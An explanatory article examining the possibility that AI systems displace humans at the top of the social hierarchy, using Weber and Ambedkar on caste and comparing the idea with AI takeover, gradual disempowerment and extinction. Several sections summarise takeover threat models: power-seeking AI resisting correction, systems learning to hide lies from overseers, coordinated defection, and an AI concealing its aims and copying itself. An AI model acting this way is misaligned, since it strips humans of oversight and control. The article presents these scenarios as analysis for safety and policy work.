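# AI Systems Displacing Humans at the Top of the Social Hierarchy

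## What it means for AI to displace humans at the top

Hierarchy displacement is a possible outcome of advanced AI in which people survive and society carries on, but AI systems hold the highest positions of wealth, authority and standing, and humans rank below them. This could happen without anyone going hungry or to prison. A woman in such a society might have a flat, a doctor, a vote and a monthly payment from the state. AI systems would manage the company that owns her building, draw up the budget that funds her payment, and hear her appeal if the payment stopped. She could complain to a human official, who would put the complaint to the AI system that advises him and read her its answer. No law would forbid her to become a judge or found a bank, but neither she nor anyone she knew would do so, because every such post would go to an AI system.

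The phrase is a descriptive label, not the name of a school or theory. Most of the relevant research appears under the term "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in running them. Whether the woman in the flat has lost a place "at the top" also depends on what "the top" means, which sociologists have debated for a century.

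### Power, wealth and standing

A social hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups by power, wealth and standing. The three-part scheme comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, in *Class, Status, Party*, an essay first published in 1921. Weber defined power as the chance that a person or group will get its way in some shared undertaking even when others in it resist. He then described three kinds of group through which a community distributes power. The members of a class share a position in the market, which depends above all on whether they own property. A status group shares a degree of social honour and the style of life that goes with it. A party organises to win power directly, and may do so in a state or in a social club. (Strictly, Weber treats wealth and honour as possible sources of power, so setting the three side by side simplifies him a little.)

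A group can rank high on one dimension and low on another because people gain wealth and honour in different ways. Anyone with something to sell can profit from trade, whatever their birth or manners. Honour depends on what other people think of you, and those who already have it tend to withhold it from the newly rich. Weber's example is the parvenu, a newly rich man whom the old families never fully accept, however well he copies them. They will accept his descendants, provided they have had the right education and have never worked for their money. The American political boss of Weber's day, by contrast, deliberately gave up honour.

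B. R. Ambedkar, the Indian jurist and campaigner against caste, made a similar point against socialists who held that property was the only source of power. In "Annihilation of Caste", an essay in *Dr. Babasaheb Ambedkar Writings and Speeches* (1979), he asked why millionaires in India obey penniless holy men. He also described how the plebeians, the common citizens of Rome, won the right to elect one of the two consuls, but an oracle controlled by priests from the patrician nobility had to approve the winner. In his account, the priests rejected any plebeian likely to stand up to the patricians, saying the goddess disapproved. Ambedkar's details are shaky (he puts the oracle at Delphi, which is in Greece), though patricians did for a long time monopolise the Roman priesthoods that could block public business. The error doesn't undermine his point that a group can win an office without winning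 the power that is supposed to come with it.

AI systems fit awkwardly into this scheme. They are legally property. Weber did not count slaves as a class because they do not use goods or services for themselves on the market, and by the same reasoning an AI system that earns a fortune for its owner has no class position. Its standing depends on people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that whether an AI can belong to a political community depends partly on who does the recognising. For now, humans do. Lacking a class position and depending on humans for standing does not rule out power, since the Mamluks were slave soldiers and ended up ruling Egypt.

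Weber also thought that market position becomes more important during technical and economic upheaval, and that honour regains its importance once conditions settle. If that holds for AI, AI systems would gain control of money and decisions well before anybody looked up to them, and deference would follow later. This is a conjecture from an essay about human groups, but it is a reason not to treat many people's current low opinion of AI as a sign that power isn't shifting.

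The apex of a hierarchy is the position whose holders direct others and take direction from no one above them. Large societies rarely have a single apex. A president answers to courts and voters, a chief executive to a board, and the board to shareholders. Humans hold the apex today in the sense that each of these chains of authority, followed upwards, ends in people. If AI displaced humans at the top, the chains would end in AI systems, and people would still live and work further down.

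### Caste and closure

Only some hierarchies let people climb. Closure is how a group keeps outsiders from entering its rank. In Weber's account, it hardens gradually. Members of a circle first visit and marry only one another; then a customary preference for members in certain jobs becomes a legal monopoly on certain offices. Weber treats caste as the extreme form of closure, in which ritual also guarantees distinctions that law and convention already enforce.

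Ambedkar thought the ritual was a side issue. In "Castes in India", a paper he read at Columbia University in 1916, he reviewed four earlier definitions of caste and argued that ideas about pollution had become attached to it only because priests happened to hold the highest rank. He thought the essential feature was endogamy, the rule that people marry within their own group. On his account, a caste system divides a population that already shares a culture, and the marriage rule keeps the groups from merging again. "Annihilation of Caste" adds that caste divides labourers as well as labour. It assigns people their work in advance, by their parents' rank and regardless of aptitude, and places the resulting groups in a hierarchy.

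Ambedkar called this arrangement graded inequality. *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality* (Hominh, 2024) uses the idea to explain why such orders last. Every group except the lowest has somebody beneath it and therefore something to lose. Ambedkar's example is the Shudras, the lowest of the four main ranks of Hindu society. He held them responsible for the atrocities against the "untouchables" below them, although the Shudras would be better off if the system ended.

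Scholars have long disputed whether caste exists outside South Asia. In a 1960 article, "Caste in India and the United States", the American anthropologist Gerald Berreman argued that it does. His half of Berreman and Mayer's encyclopedia entry *Caste* defines a caste society as one made up of ranked, culturally distinct groups whose membership is decided by birth. He notes that endogamy is a common but not universal way of ensuring this. Weber wrote that a caste order brings the lower groups to acknowledge the greater honour of the higher. Berreman disagreed. He found that people at the bottom nearly always dispute their rank, and that the order holds because the dominant group can punish those who violate it. This makes the order fragile when the balance of power changes.

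Later ethnographers of India mostly moved away from comparison and treated Hindu society as unique, as Sharma recounts in *Berreman Revisited*. The journalist Isabel Wilkerson revived the comparison for a wide readership. In *America's Enduring Caste System*, an essay for The New York Times, she calls caste "the infrastructure of our divisions," meaning an artificial ranking that keeps operating whether or not people can see it.

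Caste injustice continues today. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, yet Hominh cites official figures of more than 50,000 caste-based crimes in 2020 against Dalits (the people whom caste Hindus treat as untouchable) and other groups outside the four ranks, a rise of 9.3% in a year. The offences included forcing victims to eat or drink noxious substances. A comparison with AI can borrow only the structure of caste, without suggesting that the two wrongs are equally serious.

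Much of the structure does carry over. Rank would depend on whether one is human or machine, and nobody could move from one group to the other. Adrian Mayer, in the Indian half of the encyclopedia entry, writes that a whole local group can sometimes rise by giving up widow remarriage or taking a new name, but no such change would turn a group of humans into AI systems. Work would also depend on rank. AI systems would do whatever required judgement, and humans would perhaps keep the work of providing company and performing ceremonies.

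The hierarchy would also need a belief to justify it. Berreman lists purity in India, honour in Swat and supposed genetic ability in the United States. For AI the obvious candidate is competence, and AI systems might really be more competent than humans. Ambedkar could answer the racial defence of caste by pointing out that Brahmins and leatherworkers in the Punjab come from the same stock. Opponents of ranking AI above humans could not make the same reply, because humans and AI systems really are different kinds of thing. They would have to argue that being better at a job does not entitle anyone to rule.

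An order with AI above humans would lack caste's endogamy and ritual purity. AI systems do not marry, and nobody believes that contact with humans pollutes them. Such an order would therefore not be a caste system by Ambedkar's definition, though it comes close by Berreman's. "Caste-like order" is the safer term for a hierarchy in which rank depends on what one was born or made as, and effort cannot change it.

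In Berreman's account, people in a class system belong to a rank because they display certain attributes, while people in a caste system display the attributes because they belong to the rank, and their individual qualities do not affect it. If AI systems won every senior post by doing the work better, their rank would depend on their attributes, and a human who worked as well would get the job. The order would become caste-like only if employers stopped considering humans individually, or if no human could possibly meet the standard. Humans lower in the hierarchy would experience the two cases in much the same way, but refusing to consider individuals is discrimination, which has familiar remedies, while a fair contest that humans always lose has no equally obvious remedy.

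Most people who write about AI and caste mean ranks among humans. Chayka, writing in The New Yorker, uses "A.I. caste system" for a future in which people with capital buy computing power to do the work and everyone else falls into a "permanent underclass". That phrase began circulating in Silicon Valley partly as a joke. The blog post *Frozen in Place* applies Wilkerson's scheme and puts AI researchers and start-up founders in the top tier, with working-class Black, Brown and Indigenous Americans at the bottom. Both accounts describe a human oligarchy, in which a few people who own or command AI rule the rest.

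### Humanity outranked, or its elite replaced

"Displacing humans at the top" can mean that AI replaces humanity as the highest-ranking kind of being on Earth (the species reading). It can also mean that AI replaces the people who run governments, firms and courts, while those institutions continue much as before (the elite reading).

The idea of machines displacing humans as the dominant species goes back at least to 13 June 1863, when The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler wrote it under the name "Cellarius". Decades later, in a preface to his novel *Erewhon*, he said the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals. He predicted that eventually "we shall find ourselves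 the inferior race".

Butler expected humans to survive under the machines, to which they would be "what the horse and the dog are to man", and probably to live better in domestication than they had in the wild. His tone was satirical (he imagined the human race longing to see a fertile union between two steam engines), but he also argued that machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He recognised that this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and that they already helped to make other machines. He closed by urging his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

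Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed this idea in two 1951 radio talks, which Gonçalves quotes at length in *Irony with a Point* (2023). In one talk, Turing supposed that machines might come to think better than people, but that people might still keep them subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments. Even so, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". In Weber's terms, people would lose standing but keep their power, so the distinction between the two appeared early in thinking about machines.

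More recent writers treat the species reading as a reason for caution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", and the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls it the "second species argument". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, cites both and explains the reasoning using chimpanzees. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees mainly because of human intelligence, since chimpanzees do not lack physical strength. If chimpanzees had had a say in creating humans, they should have been careful, and humans should likewise be careful about creating agents more intelligent than themselves.

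Carlsmith accepts the caution but finds the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and it is debatable how far intelligence explains it. A single human without education or tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and technology, built up by groups over generations, account for much of the difference. His most serious reservation is that chimpanzees did nothing to direct human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI, though he leaves open whether they will control enough of them.

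The mouse example seems to me hard to rebut. Greater intelligence does not produce dominance by itself, and something must convert that intelligence into dominance.

AI systems would most likely gain high rank through institutions that people already run, since firms and governments can give them money and authority, which chimpanzees could never give. Comparing humans under AI to gorillas under humans leaves out these institutions. Gorillas live beside human society, without wages or seats in parliament, whereas displaced humans would live in the same society as the AI systems ranked above them. Weber drew a similar distinction between peoples who live side by side, each thinking itself the best, and peoples whom a caste order ranks within one system.

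The elite reading starts inside those institutions, and Turing's other talk contains an early version of it. He predicted great opposition to intelligent machines from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. Gonçalves reads this as satire, driven by Turing's hope that machines would turn powerful intellectuals into ordinary people and so help to spread power through society. Yet a few sentences later Turing expects the machines to "take control", and refers his listeners to *Erewhon*. Machines could make humans more equal to one another and still rank above them all. Gonçalves's hopeful interpretation also relies on individuals, rather than large corporations or states, educating the machines, but today a handful of large companies train the leading systems.

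The two readings differ in who loses. On the elite reading, few people lose immediately, because most have never been at the top of any hierarchy. A warehouse worker who takes orders from an AI system instead of a human manager has not obviously dropped in rank. But she loses the possibility that she or her daughter might one day be the manager, and she can no longer say that people like her ultimately run things.

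### Who decides, who owns, who can rise

Three tests make it possible to check the scenario against evidence. The first is who makes the decisions. Under Weber's definition of power, the cases to examine are those where people and the AI system disagree. A human signature on a decision is weak evidence of human control if the signer always follows the system's advice. Such a signer may be only a figurehead, who keeps the title of an office while someone or something else makes its decisions. The useful evidence is how often people overrule an AI system, whether their decision stands, and what consequences they face for overruling it.

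The second test is ownership. Weber thought that property gives its holders a near-monopoly on turning wealth into capital, and with it the chance to live off the returns. Applying this test to AI means finding out who holds the assets and who can spend the income. A shareholder register is only part of the evidence, because legal title can be separate from practical control, just as office was from power in Ambedkar's account of Rome.

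The third test is whether a human can still rise to the top, which a count of the humans there now does not measure. *Can gender inequality be created without inter-group discrimination?* (Huet, Gargiulo and Pratto, 2020) shows how a group can lose that chance without anyone intending it. The paper simulates 40 agents that meet in random pairs and revise their opinions of one another and of themselves. Half the agents give more weight to the relative rank of whoever is speaking. No agent is prejudiced or sorts the others into groups, yet the rank-conscious half takes the best places, and no agent from the other half gets above roughly the twelfth rank. The model concerns gender and leaves out nearly everything about real careers, so it gives no estimate for AI. It does show that the absence of a rule against humans would be weak evidence that they could still rise to the top.

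There is no separate test for standing, because esteem is hard to measure and a group can keep it long after losing everything else, as many royal families have. The third test captures standing indirectly, since whoever appoints people to the top posts chooses those they consider worthy.

The tests can give different results for the same society. If a few people own the AI systems and can overrule them, while nobody else can rise, the society is a human oligarchy, however much of the work the machines do. If AI systems make the decisions but people still own the shares, those people are rentiers whose income depends on arrangements they no longer control. Humans are fully displaced only if AI systems both make the decisions and own the assets, and no human can join them at the top.

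## How displacement differs from AI takeover and extinction

Displacement is an outcome, while an AI takeover is one way of reaching it. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against the will of the people responsible for them. This could lead to displacement, in which humans survive but no longer hold the top position, or to extinction, in which no humans survive. Displacement could also happen without a takeover.

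Displacement, takeover, and extinction can differ in whether any AI intends the outcome, how fast it happens, whether an AI must disobey someone, whether humans survive, and whether people could reverse it. How they differ depends on the argument behind each scenario, and the argument for takeover is the best known.

### Why AI systems might seize power

Carlsmith, though wary of the comparison with chimpanzees, sets out the case for expecting a takeover in six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, and it has a fairly accurate idea of what power over people would allow it to do. The premises are:

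1. Building APS systems will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that sometimes do but look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars' worth in total).
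5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each of the six premises a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones held. In April 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

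The prediction that AI systems will seek power rests on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue power because it serves most goals. An agent can usually do more for its objective if it keeps running, prevents changes to that objective, improves its own abilities, and acquires technology and resources. Carlsmith points to an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, yet the players learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. The experiment is evidence that agents learn to gather useful things, but it is much weaker evidence that they would fight people for them, because nobody in the game was trying to switch the players off.

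Many kinds of AI misbehavior would not threaten humans' place at the top of the social hierarchy. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly supplies only one of two towns. People could suffer badly, but the system makes no effort to keep control of the grid. A power-seeking system would resist correction, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not plan ways to avoid removal.

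People might deploy power-seeking systems even if they suspected trouble. Carlsmith compares these systems to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than humans, which will design a vaccine or plan an election campaign in return for food. In a pandemic somebody would ask them for the vaccine, and such requests would gradually give the chimpanzees influence outside the laboratory. He thinks people may well notice and stop AI systems that start to grab power. But a developer who penalises a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that someone would catch, which would hide the problem without fixing it.

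Writers disagree about how sudden a takeover has to be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses "AI takeover" as another name for sudden loss of control, in which a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. It compares this to the 1973 military coup in Chile. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a sudden change or a single AI. Many competing AI systems could shut humans out of power, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human institution rules it. A takeover could therefore take years. It differs from other ways of losing power in that the AI systems disobey humans.

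### What people would lose

Carlsmith's fifth premise moves from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds a gap in that step because power can mean either the ability to do things or control over other people. Controlling people takes something from them, but a researcher who cures cancer and grows rich can do more than before, and so can her patients. Instrumental convergence is a claim about the ability to do things, so it does not directly imply that humans lose whatever AI systems gain.

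Bales distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, a power that could interfere with you at will dominates you even if it never does. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Disenfranchisement means that humanity no longer influences the course of civilisation. The woman in the state-funded flat would not be incapacitated, because she could still live decently. But she would be dominated, because AI systems could stop her payment, and disenfranchised, because neither she nor anyone like her would have a say in where society was going.

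If sufficiently capable AI systems ran armies and economies, they could control people whenever they chose, and domination in Pettit's sense follows fairly directly from that. It is harder to explain why they would use that control. An AI system might want human labour, or might want to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. Bales notes that both motives apply only in a middle range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems could not control people, and much stronger ones would have little use for human work and little to fear from human anger. Even within this range, an AI might gain more from trade than from force, since people would retaliate and could ally with other AI systems.

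Incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend mostly on the scope of an AI's goals. A system that must advise on one stock trade within the next minute needs few resources. But if a system's goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, it has a reason to take everything, including what people need to live, even if they pose no threat. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

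Bales's analysis makes it hard to explain how a takeover could produce a lasting hierarchy. Very powerful AI systems would not need human subordinates, so something else would have to keep people alive and in reasonable conditions. He mentions that the systems might have some minimal concern for humans, or that humans might hold weapons destructive enough to make taking their remaining resources too risky.

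### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which no AI system has to plot or rebel. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, in the limited sense that they broadly produce what people want. A customer in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages and because she has earned some money herself, but no law of economics guarantees that this will continue.

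Their next premise is that two things keep institutions serving people. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

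AI could remove institutions' need for people. Firms that kept humans in charge would lose business to firms that did not, and states would face similar pressure from rival states. Once machines did the work, people would also be less able to steer institutions deliberately, since a strike achieves little when the employer can replace the strikers with software. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.

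Researchers who warn of displacement draw their best historical evidence from the state. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and motivated soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. Even a dictator depends on police and soldiers who might refuse an order, and an automated security force would end that dependence. Norway is a partial exception. It was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil revenue apparently does less damage where institutions are already strong. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, hospitals and tax office, and AI could remove that need as well.

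The argument about culture is similar but has less evidence behind it. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which set a rough limit on how harmful a widespread belief could be. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on among themselves, an idea could spread no matter how much it harmed people.

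Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions works in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. A government could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but citizens who once funded the state would then come to depend on it, so the state would gain leverage over them as they lost leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people's loss of influence in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another until people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

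Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. As a cultural parallel, they cite Indigenous peoples in North America. Many Indigenous artists there now have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. Displacement mostly matches the relative kind, with the added condition that AI systems, rather than a group of humans, take the vacated places at the top.

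### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Gradual causes can also lead to an abrupt collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive risk comes from one superintelligent system that causes a sudden catastrophe, with harm that accelerates rapidly and spreads everywhere at once. An accumulative risk comes from many systems, whose smaller harms spread through particular sectors and slowly weaken society's resilience until a shock causes an unrecoverable collapse.

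Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes and surveillance have destroyed trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, riots follow and regional conflicts grow into wars. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Such interconnection makes a global collapse more plausible, but it does less to show that humanity could not recover.

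Kasirzadeh's scenario begins much like displacement but ends with the power failing, whereas power stations would keep working well in a society where AI had displaced humans. Bales (2025) similarly argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that interacting harms could plausibly lead to catastrophe even if no AI agent has insatiable goals and no single actor dominates the world. He also argues that extreme concentration of power and "systemic disempowerment" deserve attention alongside takeover.

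The AI researcher Paul Christiano had already linked a gradual loss of control to a sudden one. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) calls the gradual part "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. In his scenario, machine learning widens this gap between easily measured goals and other goals, so companies and governments get better and better at hitting measurable targets that no longer match what people care about. Police forces lower the number of reported crimes by suppressing complaints. Investors who try to do some good with their profits are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing that they have. There may be no moment when everyone agrees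 that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while.

The sudden part of Christiano's scenario, "going out with a bang", resembles Carlsmith's argument. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. During a war or a natural disaster, so many of them might stop cooperating at the same time that recovery would be impossible. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders.

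Christiano attributes both parts to a failure to make AI systems try to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every system did what its user asked. This disagreement matters more for displacement than the question of speed does, because whether better-behaved AI would be a remedy depends on who is right.

### Five questions and four cases

| Scenario | Does any AI intend it? | How fast does it come? | Must an AI disobey? | Do humans survive? | Could people reverse it? |
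|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Yes, usually as a means to other goals | Days to decades | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely, because the AI systems would resist |
| Extinction through AI | Not necessarily | Suddenly or slowly | Not if it comes slowly | No | No |
| Accumulative collapse | No | Slow damage, then a sudden break | No | Perhaps some | No, by definition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not necessarily | Probably years or decades | No | At first, and perhaps not later | Yes at first, with growing difficulty |
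| Human oligarchy | No, though its owners may | Suddenly or slowly | No | Yes | Yes, if the owners agree or lose control |
| Hierarchy displacement | Not necessarily | Suddenly or slowly | No | Yes, by definition | Depends on how AI keeps its rank |

Displacement shares at least one answer with every other scenario, so the answer to any one of the five questions is not enough to identify it. Specific cases show the boundaries between the scenarios more clearly than the questions do.

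If an AI killed everyone, it would not have displaced humans in the social hierarchy, because no humans would be left to hold a lower rank. Chin summarises a fictional version of this outcome, in which a superintelligent system creates biological weapons and builds drones. The AI systems left behind might rank one another, but humans would have no place in that ranking, just as dodos have no place in the ranking of human society.

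Suppose that every AI system is perfectly obedient and that twelve people own them all. The systems farm the land, run the banks and police the streets. Everyone else has lost their wages and any chance of rising, and their lives might look exactly as they would under AI rule. But this is a human oligarchy, because the twelve owners hold final authority and could order the systems to share out the wealth. Other people would still have human rulers to petition, tax or try to overthrow, although an obedient robot police force would make overthrowing them very hard.

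The twelve owners' grandchildren might understand little about the businesses they inherited and leave every decision to AI advisers. Something similar could happen in an elected government. A finance minister has full legal authority to reject a budget drafted by an AI system, but she cannot check the reasoning behind it without asking another AI system, and the last minister who rejected a draft caused a recession and lost office. She signs it, as her successors will sign later ones. In practice, the minister has become a figurehead and the AI advisers hold the top position in economic policy, though they have never disobeyed anyone or sought power.

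By the test of who makes the decisions, a minister who could say no is still in charge only if markets, voters or her own officials would not force her to back down. In that case she is merely delegating. A displaced minister would sign the same budgets, so this form of displacement is hard to see from outside.

In the last case, AI systems do rebel. They take control of the armed forces and the electricity supply, but guarantee every human food, housing, medical care and elected local councils. The only things they forbid humans to build are rival AI systems and certain weapons. Bales notes that these bans might be all an AI needs to protect itself, and that governments already restrict private access to some technologies. Takeover and displacement happen together here. People could live more comfortably than under the twelve owners, but they would owe their comfort to rulers they had not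 chosen and could not remove.

Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happened, which he counts as a form of disenfranchisement. But they might still govern themselves, and they would live beside the AI civilisation instead of holding a low rank inside it. Of his scenarios, the closest to displacement is one in which humans and AI systems share a civilisation and the AI systems exert most of the control.

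### What follows for safety work

Much research on AI alignment tries to make each system do what its designers or users intend. Success would undercut Carlsmith's third premise, and with it most of the case for expecting a takeover. But it would not prevent the minister from becoming a figurehead, because her advisers already do what she asks. It also would not stop a company from replacing its managers after an honest AI system correctly reported that this would raise profits. If every company did this, each could get what it wanted, but no humans would be left in management.

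Alignment could even speed up displacement. Kulveit and colleagues observe that governments have reason to like AI officials they can control, because these officials will not take bribes, build a personal following or refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Employers have a reason to keep people on while AI is unreliable, but that reason weakens as the systems become more dependable.

Researchers disagree about how much danger would remain if alignment were solved. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that the field should focus on situations with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith disagrees, writing that he would feel "substantially better" if researchers solved alignment for individual systems. That view is reasonable for takeover, but extending it to displacement requires a further argument, perhaps that trustworthy AI advisers would warn people about their shrinking influence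 and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests. But warnings would help only if people could act together, because a company that keeps its human managers while its rivals replace theirs may go out of business.

Preventing displacement would not prevent a takeover either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They also suggest regularly measuring AI influence, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. A country could do all of this, with a competent human in every senior post, and still lose control to a system that had hidden its aims and copied itself onto thousands of computers. These policies would help a little, because an AI that ran fewer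 banks and weapons would start from a weaker position. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The limits cost money, so companies would try to evade them, and countries that adopted them might fall behind others.

The two problems also call for prevention at different stages. Chin notes that protection against a sudden takeover comes mainly before deployment, for instance by halting development when a model nears automating dangerous amounts of AI research. Gradual loss of control begins with general abilities that people want, so most of the prevention has to happen later, in how society uses them. Kasirzadeh recommends central, international control for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and, for accumulative risks, a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators do.

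### How a lower rank could end in extinction

Humans survive displacement by definition, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they will keep surviving. People need land, energy and raw materials, and so do data centres and robot factories. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems use these resources more productively, markets will tend to move them away from human uses. Basic necessities could then become unaffordable even while the economy produced more than ever. Entertainment in virtual worlds might stay cheap because computation would be plentiful, but food might not, because growing it takes land.

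This could happen without any sudden cut. Suppose the woman in the flat receives a payment that rises by 3% a year, while the price of food, heat and housing rises by 10% a year because AI-run businesses keep outbidding everyone else for land and power. Her payment would lose half its purchasing power in under eleven years and about 86% in thirty. A government could prevent this by linking the payment to the price of necessities or by reserving farmland for human use. It would have to keep doing so even as the reserved land became more valuable to others, and after it no longer needed her taxes, work or consent.

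Companies may also stop maintaining the farms, pipes and pharmaceutical plants that supply humans if humans account for a shrinking share of spending. In the past, a society that failed to keep its people alive also lost its workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that neglecting people need not lead to collapse once the economy and the state can run without them.

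Bales notes that even without an insatiable AI, many systems with modest needs could together use up what people require, as locusts strip a field. He also argues that disenfranchisement makes extinction more likely by removing a safeguard, since people who care whether humanity survives currently make many of the important decisions.

Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, made the most definite forecast of this kind. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result, possibly through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He thought the last humans would most probably die between 2040 and 2050. The 50% figure is one researcher's judgement, not the output of a model that others could check. The mechanism is easier to assess than the number. It requires industries that can sustain themselves without human labour, competition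 that rewards them for expanding, and no authority both willing and able to reserve enough land and energy for people. If all three conditions held, displacement would eventually lead to extinction.

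## How work, income and ownership could pass to AI

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their leverage over firms and governments once AI can do their work for less money.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay from June 2026, Borretti traces this loss upwards through society. The essay assumes that AI can do all mental and physical work at least as well as people, and more cheaply. Workers lose their jobs first. Company owners lose their position next, because AI-run companies don't need them and the state can take their property. The people who run the state lose power last, because states that leave decisions to AI defeat states that wait for humans to decide. Borretti argues against people who hope to escape the "permanent underclass" by joining an AI company and collecting shares while there is still time.

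The essay assumes, without trying to prove it, that businesses will have replaced most workers by 2036 or earlier, and argues that everything else follows. But a clerk, a shareholder and a president hold their positions for different reasons, so the claim that AI will displace them needs a separate argument for each.

### What cheap AI would do to wages

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how the first step might look inside a large office-based company, where many junior employees support a few senior ones. In their example, set in 2030, the company can buy an AI system that works 20% faster and 10% better than its junior staff and does one employee's work for $10,000 a year. At first the company recruits fewer juniors, then none, without firing anyone. Later versions of the system work better when the juniors don't interrupt them, and the company begins layoffs when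 a recession or a bad quarter gives it an occasion. Managers lose their jobs next, and eventually a few boards replace their chief executives too.

Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They admit that the last stage is their most speculative, because human chief executives might have an advantage for years in their feel for long-range planning and local conditions. Regulators, unions and sceptical investors could slow the earlier stages.

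Cheap AI also limits what people who keep their jobs can earn. If an AI system costs *r* dollars an hour and does a task *k* times as fast as a person, an employer can buy one person-hour's worth of output for *r*/*k* dollars, so nobody doing that task can charge more than that per hour for long. For example, if an AI system costs $40 an hour and drafts contracts four times as fast as a person, a human drafter can earn at most $10 an hour. If a robot costs the same and inspects five boilers in the time a person inspects four, *k* is 1.25 and the human inspector can earn up to $32 an hour.

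| Cost of an AI-hour | Most a person can earn drafting contracts (*k* = 4) | Most a person can earn inspecting boilers (*k* = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | $10.00 an hour | $32.00 an hour |
| $2 | $0.50 an hour | $1.60 an hour |

The higher price is close to average hourly pay in the US private sector, which was $38.10 in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the official figures. AI work could become much cheaper. Drago and Laine's figure of $10,000 a year comes to about $4.80 an hour for full-time work.

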